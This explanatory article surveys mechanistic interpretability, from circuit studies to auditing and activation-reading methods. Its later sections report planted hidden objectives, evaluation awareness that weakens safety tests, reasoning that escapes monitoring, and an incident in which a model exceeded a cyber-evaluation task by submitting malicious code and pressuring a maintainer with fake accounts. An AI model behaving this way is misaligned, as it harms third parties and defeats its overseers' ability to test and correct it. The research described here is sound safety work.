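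Unfamiliar inputs would be a hard test of whether neuron descriptions explain a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what texts Goodfire's results are based on. The post suggests trying strings of nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. It also proposes that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell people more than they could have guessed from the prompt.

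## Circuits: tracing the steps from input to answer

To find out how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to follow the connections between its parts. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. If a large language model is too big to reverse-engineer, attempts to find circuits should fail as models grow.

### From photographs to language models

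*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, was the first of the Circuits articles, which OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. It explains some of the weights of InceptionV1, the network that sorts photographs. One neuron in the network detects curves at a certain angle and takes its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from a simple detector at the same angle are positive along the shape of a curve and small or negative around it, so the later neuron responds when short curves line up along a longer one. The researchers also set all the weights of such a detector by hand, following their own description, and it behaved much like the original.

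They argued that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah named this kind of work "mechanistic interpretability" at a time when, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps of image classifiers. Unlike a saliency map, a circuit should show what the network did with the pixels that mattered.

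Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the field, comparing it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Olah extends the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, where the weights are the compiled program and the architecture is the machine that runs it. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They had made much less progress with MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of their work.

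### Induction heads

In the two-layer models, they found a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a story and the latest word is "Mrs". Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

1. At the earlier "Dursley", a previous-token head adds the information that the word before it was "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", an induction head in the next layer looks for tokens that came after "Mrs", and so attends to "Dursley".
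3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the new "Mrs", which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this. A head scores an earlier token using only the contents of that token's stream and the current token's stream, and before any head has acted, the stream at "Dursley" has no information about "Mrs". The circuit doesn't depend on particular words. When Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places.

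In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting later parts of a text better than earlier ones, and measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models got better at predicting repeated phrases from *Harry Potter* but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

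Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture to let a head use the token before the one it was scoring. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise showed hardly any in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The same experiment was less conclusive in small models with MLPs, and the researchers did not run it on their largest models.

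"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that a model with 13 billion weights had induction heads that did more than copy. When a text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in another language that corresponded to the word due next. Induction heads therefore exist in larger models, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning there is correlational.

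### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a clock with 113 numbers. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, or two o'clock. The network also adds angles, but it represents each angle by its sine and cosine. For a number $a$ it produces $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two inputs:

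$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This equals 1, the highest possible value, when $c$ is the right answer. With a single value of $k$, a wrong answer can score almost as high. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 when $k = 14$. The network therefore adds up the results for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score 1.40.

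Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with their formulas. Formulas that each used a single value of $k$ described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and substituting them for those neurons raised the loss by 3% without affecting accuracy. The account also implies that the output depends on only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each $k$. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. A wrong explanation would be very unlikely to pass all these tests.

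Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. The network soon memorised its training examples, but did badly on other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when it suddenly improved. They measured how well the network could do with only the five values of $k$, and found that the circuit had been forming since about the 1,400th pass.

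Another network may solve the same problem differently, so knowing the task isn't enough to know the algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that do this kind of addition without trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in an image-generating network. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and did only one thing.

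### Choosing a name in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model trained on ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 attention heads that do most of the work. A simple rule would give the right answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The heads carry out roughly this rule:

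- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Some induction heads, working with previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route.
- At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads fetch this information from the second "John" and make later heads attend less to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
- Also at "to", name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

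The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect on only one later part of the model. By altering the prompts, they found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first appearance, and that the position matters more. The model therefore uses something like a pointer to that position, a fact nobody could have inferred from its answers.

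The simple rule doesn't account for two more groups of heads. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers mostly take over when the main ones fail. When the researchers disabled all the main name movers, the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then set three tests for their explanation. Let $F$ be the average score of the right name minus the average score of the wrong one. For the whole model $M$, $F$ is 3.56. To run the circuit $C$ alone, they fixed every other head at its average output on similar sentences with unrelated names.

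| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ | The circuit achieves 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | The two stay close after removing any set of heads $K$ from both | Passed for random sets and whole groups, failed for sets chosen to break it |
| Minimality | Every head makes a difference, at least once some others are gone | Passed, though some heads contribute little more than 1% |

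A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, but it was a worse explanation. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed that test. However, a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, so the full circuit was still missing something important.

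The circuit also implies that mentioning Mary again should cause errors, because the model works by detecting which name is repeated. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the test still supports their account because it could easily have failed.

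They did not explain the MLP layers, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. The model can also prefer "Mary" to "John" without answering "Mary", which got an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

The result is mixed evidence about whether larger models can be understood this way. The researchers explained much of one behaviour without understanding the rest of the model. But the model used 26 of its 144 heads to complete one simple type of sentence, and GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still named scalability as a challenge for the field.

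Researchers soon automated part of the search. In 2023, Wang's co-author Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a program that removes a model's connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the answer. On a task where GPT-2 small has to predict a later year than the one in the prompt, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. People still had to work out what the connections did.

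### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer turned one set into the other. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features from a large dictionary each time. Each feature has fixed weights that determine what activates it and what it adds to the output, so researchers can trace its connections much as they would trace a neuron's.

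In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the imitation of every later MLP as well:

$$\hat{m}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{k \to l}\, f^{\,k}$$

Here $f^k$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $k$, $W_{k \to l}$ contains what each of them adds at layer $l$, and $\hat{m}^{\,l}$ is the predicted MLP output at that layer. An ordinary transcoder may need similar features in several layers to represent information that persists, while the cross-layer version can use a single feature, which makes the circuit shorter.

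Replacing all the MLPs this way gives a new model that is only roughly equivalent to the original. In an 18-layer test model, the two agreed on the most likely next token about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as unexplained terms. They also fix the attention heads' shares at their values in the original model. The result reproduces the original output exactly for that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

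$$\text{influence of } s \text{ on } t = f_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Texas" feature had a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 0.5, it would add 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input (these numbers are invented). A program calculates all such influences and discards the weak ones. The rest form an attribution graph, a diagram of the paths from the words of the prompt to the answer. People then group similar features and label them.

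### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the state's capital, or simply by having learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

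The attribution graph contained two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the stronger path, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two sets of features activated features for saying "Austin". The weaker path did not pass through Texas.

The researchers then intervened in the original model, because the graph described a replacement model and might not apply to the original. They suppressed the Texas features and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the features for the state help determine the answer. The result would be hard to explain if the model had only associated Dallas with Austin. The researchers chose which features to group and how strongly to change them, but a different method found a similar intermediate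 step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

### A sum and its explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds small numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other uses the last digits of the inputs, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the answer, 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

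When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding because its training rewarded right answers without showing it how to compute them internally.

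In tests with planted hints, researchers can show that an explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. Here they can compare the explanation with an account of the computation. However, Claude explained its answer only after giving it, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. This makes the case weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

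### What the graphs leave out

The researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the cases they published come from that quarter. A person needed several hours to analyse even a short prompt, and the graphs captured only part of the computation.

One limitation is that the method holds each head's attention fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from the token "Mary" to the token "to" but not why a head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Where heads attend is most of what needs explaining in the name-completion task and in induction heads. In July 2025, Anthropic published an extension that also traces which features cause a head to attend to a particular token.

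The errors the researchers add back are another gap, since a path that runs through them ends in something nobody can interpret. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend partly on a feature staying off. And a transcoder could predict an MLP's output correctly without following the same steps as the MLP. The interventions reduce this worry for the groups of features the researchers tested, but not for the rest of the graph.

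### Training models to have few connections

OpenAI's sparse-circuits project, published in November 2025, tried to make the circuits themselves simpler. The researchers trained small transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then took a set of simple tasks and, for each one, removed as many parts of the model as they could without making it fail.

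One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

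Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same performance. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of equal ability, which rules out training a leading model this way for now. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to the sparse model would carry over to the other, but these results were preliminary.

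### Circuit tracing in 2026

Anthropic released its tracing software to the public in May 2025, so people outside the company can make attribution graphs for small open models. *How To Open the Black Box* presents cross-layer transcoders and weight-sparse transformers as complementary approaches.

AI agents can do some of the hours of work that each graph requires, but it is hard to tell how good they are at it. An obvious test is to have an agent rediscover a known circuit, but the agent may simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 name-completion circuit from memory, down to the numbers of individual heads. The reply wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Wang's team, who worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

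Researchers have traced, at least in part, how a commercial model reaches an answer. These results go against the strong version of the argument from size, which is that nobody can do this for a large model. But the results don't refute Lillicrap and Kording's point that a complete account of a network might be as long as the network itself. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and a collection of them isn't yet a description of the model. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

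### More than one circuit

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network has only one correct explanation. They trained very small networks on tasks such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, and checked every possible circuit. In a single network, they found dozens of circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret each circuit as a combination of logical steps.

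The lamp shows how this can happen. Suppose one network contains the neurons of both lamp networks, the counting pair C and D and the comparing pair E and F, and averages the two methods:

Lamp = ReLU((C − 2D + E + F) / 2)

If a researcher fixes E and F at their average values, the output is 0.75 when the lamp should be on and 0.25 when it should be off. Fixing C and D instead gives the same numbers. If anything above 0.5 counts as on, either pair alone reproduces the lamp's behaviour, so two researchers could publish different explanations that both pass this test.

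Wang and colleagues tested completeness because they had anticipated this kind of case. Disabling C and D destroys a circuit made of only those two neurons, but the whole network still works because of E and F. The test therefore shows that each explanation is half of the right one. This resolves the problem when the competing circuits are parts of a larger mechanism, but not when people interpret the same parts as different algorithms.

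Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but the two explanations of the lamp make different predictions when both switches rest halfway, so someone who picked one because it worked in tests could be wrong on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a well-defined measure of how well an explanation fits a model. If they are right, researchers could use more than the model's outputs to compare rival explanations. Very small networks may also exaggerate the problem, because a task with only four possible inputs gives an experimenter few ways to tell explanations apart.

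### When interventions mislead

A faithfulness score such as 87% depends on both the circuit and how researchers disable the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues got erratic results when they set the outputs of heads to zero, so they replaced them with average values instead. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that seemingly small choices of this kind can considerably change the scores of published circuits.

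Patching can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the answer but is always 0. For the two prompts, the activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). If a researcher copies only the part along the direction (1, 1) from the first prompt to the second, the second activation becomes (0, 2). Its second entry is no longer 0, so the answer changes. The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway, but the researcher might conclude that the model ordinarily uses this direction.

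Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even a correct and intuitive explanation can meet Makelov's definition of an illusion, and that the illusions he had found in practice came from the way he trained and tested his directions. The simple example still shows that a successful patch is not enough evidence on its own. A researcher can guard against this error by checking whether the patched activation resembles ones the model produces in ordinary use, and by removing the direction as well as patching it. In the example, removing the direction also changes the answer, but only by giving the second entry another value it never normally has, so the first check matters more.

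### What counts as a circuit

Researchers don't agree on what a circuit is made of. Olah and colleagues defined it as features and the weights between them. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, which they noted was a coarser definition. An attribution graph connects features of a replacement model, along with error terms that have no meaning.

Definitions also differ on what a circuit should include. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the minimal parts of a network that are responsible for a given task. By that standard, the backup name movers probably don't belong in the GPT-2 circuit, because the model can choose the right name without them. They do belong under Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because leaving them out gives wrong predictions about what happens when other heads fail. The smaller circuit is enough to explain why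 the model wrote "Mary", but someone who wants to stop the model from doing so needs the larger one, because the backup heads may otherwise undo the change.

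## Whether looking inside does better than testing from outside

An internal explanation is most useful to the people responsible for a model if it helps them find problems that simpler tests miss. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure this with an auditing game, in which they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

### Searching for a planted objective

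The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers produced documents that attributed 52 odd preferences to reward models, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then on answers that exploited some of the preferences. The model began to exploit the others as well, so it had probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

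The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Some of them used sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed towards reward models. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

The successful teams could also search the training documents, which described the odd preferences outright, so their success doesn't show that access to activations made the difference. With only one team in the black-box condition, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer found that having the model write the user's side of a conversation often revealed its objective, and this doesn't require looking inside.

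Later studies were less favourable to white-box tools. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones, especially a second model that wrote many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so a tool's poor result may partly reflect how the agent used it.

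Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had reported something similar in 2025. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying knowledge of it. In most of their settings, the best way to extract the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

All these studies used planted flaws so that the researchers could check the answers. Flaws that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. The black-box tools also work only if the model's text reveals the flaw, which it may not do if the model recognises the audit.

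### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful. These included prompts with a jailbreak, which is text added to get around a model's safety training.

They built the task so that alarming words alone would not be enough to label a prompt correctly. Some prompts contained a harmful request but only asked how many words were in it, so the right label was "harmless". They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and disguises. All the classifiers took activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B as input.

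The researchers expected the autoencoder to help, because a probe that can use only a few interpretable features should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with new kinds of prompt. Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did not fit even the training examples well. With about 20 features, it did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

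This was partly because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The rest is harder to explain. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple ideas, or it may do so in a way the autoencoder failed to learn.

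Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but nobody can run the same check on them.

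The autoencoder did help DeepMind's researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. After they removed such clues, the linear probes had fewer accidental patterns to learn, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed.

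But simpler methods might have found the same clue. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent benefits of autoencoders with simple alternatives, including for finding accidental patterns of this kind. One alternative is to look at the texts that a linear probe responds to most strongly. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results initially misled them, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

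Although most results were negative, Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of biological misuse in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage. They also think autoencoders could help explore unexplained failures, as in the auditing game, where nobody knows in advance what to train a probe to find. But they concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and made research on them a lower priority.

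Both methods compared in this episode were white-box, and the older one, which needs fewer resources, did better. The result therefore doesn't count against looking inside models, although people sometimes cite it that way.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

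Under the pragmatic approach, researchers measure progress on a proxy task, a problem they can test today that resembles one they will eventually need to solve. Research can still begin with curiosity, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends limiting the time for exploration and then using a proxy task to check whether it produced progress. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only if those fail. An interpretability team that follows this advice might therefore solve a problem with a black-box method.

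In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised safety tests as tests, so the researchers changed its activations to make it less aware of this and watched how its behaviour changed. Simple steering, which pushes activations along one direction, did better than more complex methods. The researchers needed access to the model's activations, but not an explanation of how it recognises tests.

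A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to break models down completely into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

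DeepMind's researchers changed course largely because their methods had done poorly against simple ones. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with a growing need for evidence from inside models. Several AI systems had attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes.

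### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves in it much as it would in ordinary use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined in one set of evaluations could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked to. Two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in these tests. AISI found this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

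Models' suspicion that they are being evaluated has become more common. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The result comes from a larger study, which AISI summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

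Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of 1,000 runs, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it behaves well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing could be about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If all 1,000 runs were informative and it behaved well in every one, the limit would be 0.3%.

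The worst case may be far from the truth. A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and may do so just as often in ordinary use. Its conclusion may also have no effect on its behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and observe how its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

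Anthropic looks for such awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is not comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from a different test and counted any run in which the model considered that it might be being tested.

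As cheema points out, the 43% does not measure whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding how much to trust the results. Steering the model away from awareness in the same conversations would help fill it, although steering can also affect behaviour in other ways. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions that Mythos has shown awareness without any sign of it in its written reasoning, so reading the text more carefully won't always be enough. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access too.

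### Investigating an attack on real people

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

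AISI investigated by recreating the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

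The researchers learned this from the model's actions, written reasoning and answers, without needing its activations. They could not settle this way whether the model represented the targets as real when it attacked. It might have been mistaken about them or written an excuse. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable work into them, including this one. The answer would affect how developers try to fix the problem. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful actions as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasoned that nothing was real, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

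Later models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to greater awareness of being evaluated. Either explanation would produce the same behaviour in the tests.

### Turning activations into sentences

An investigator who doesn't know what to probe for might prefer a description in ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on activation oracles, which it describes as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher copies an activation from the model under study into the oracle and asks, for example, whether the studied model has a goal that doesn't appear in its output.

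The oracle may invent an answer, since it is a language model and can write a plausible one whether or not the activation contains the information. If the activation came from a conversation about tax, the oracle could answer that the user wants to pay less based on the topic alone. Researchers therefore test oracles on models with planted secrets that do not appear in the prompt and can't be inferred from its topic. Oracles have passed such tests. An oracle's answer about a motive that nobody planted can't be checked this way, because the right answer isn't known.

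Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate activations into text with natural language autoencoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method has to rebuild the activation, but it does so from a written description. One model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

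This check works without planted secrets, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence in a description is true. Suppose a description says that the model suspects a test and that the user is a retired engineer. The reconstruction might be good entirely because of the claim about the test. A researcher could delete the claim about the engineer and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the claim has no support. But even a claim that improves the reconstruction might work as a kind of code, if the two models have learned in training to use certain words for information that the words don't normally express. Researchers still need to intervene on the original model to show that it uses the information.

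*The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more pessimistic. It objects that one can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the model that describes the activation may hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no describing model. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

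An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the table of weights that normally turns the final list into scores for the next token. This often produces nonsense in earlier layers, because the same information can lie along different directions in different layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change. It measures how a very small change to the stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

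$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $t'$ is the same token or a later one, and $W_U$ is the table that produces the scores. The function norm rescales the list, as the model does before producing the scores.

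The averaging separates what an activation is about from how one prompt uses it. If someone asks for the capital of France, activity along a direction for France makes "Paris" more likely. Across many other texts, the same direction may mostly make "France" or "French" more likely, and the lens should show those words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it replied only by counting to five. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In tests of the model's alignment, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing these representations could bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour.

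Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions with positive strengths. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The paper compares this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared space that many brain processes can read. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

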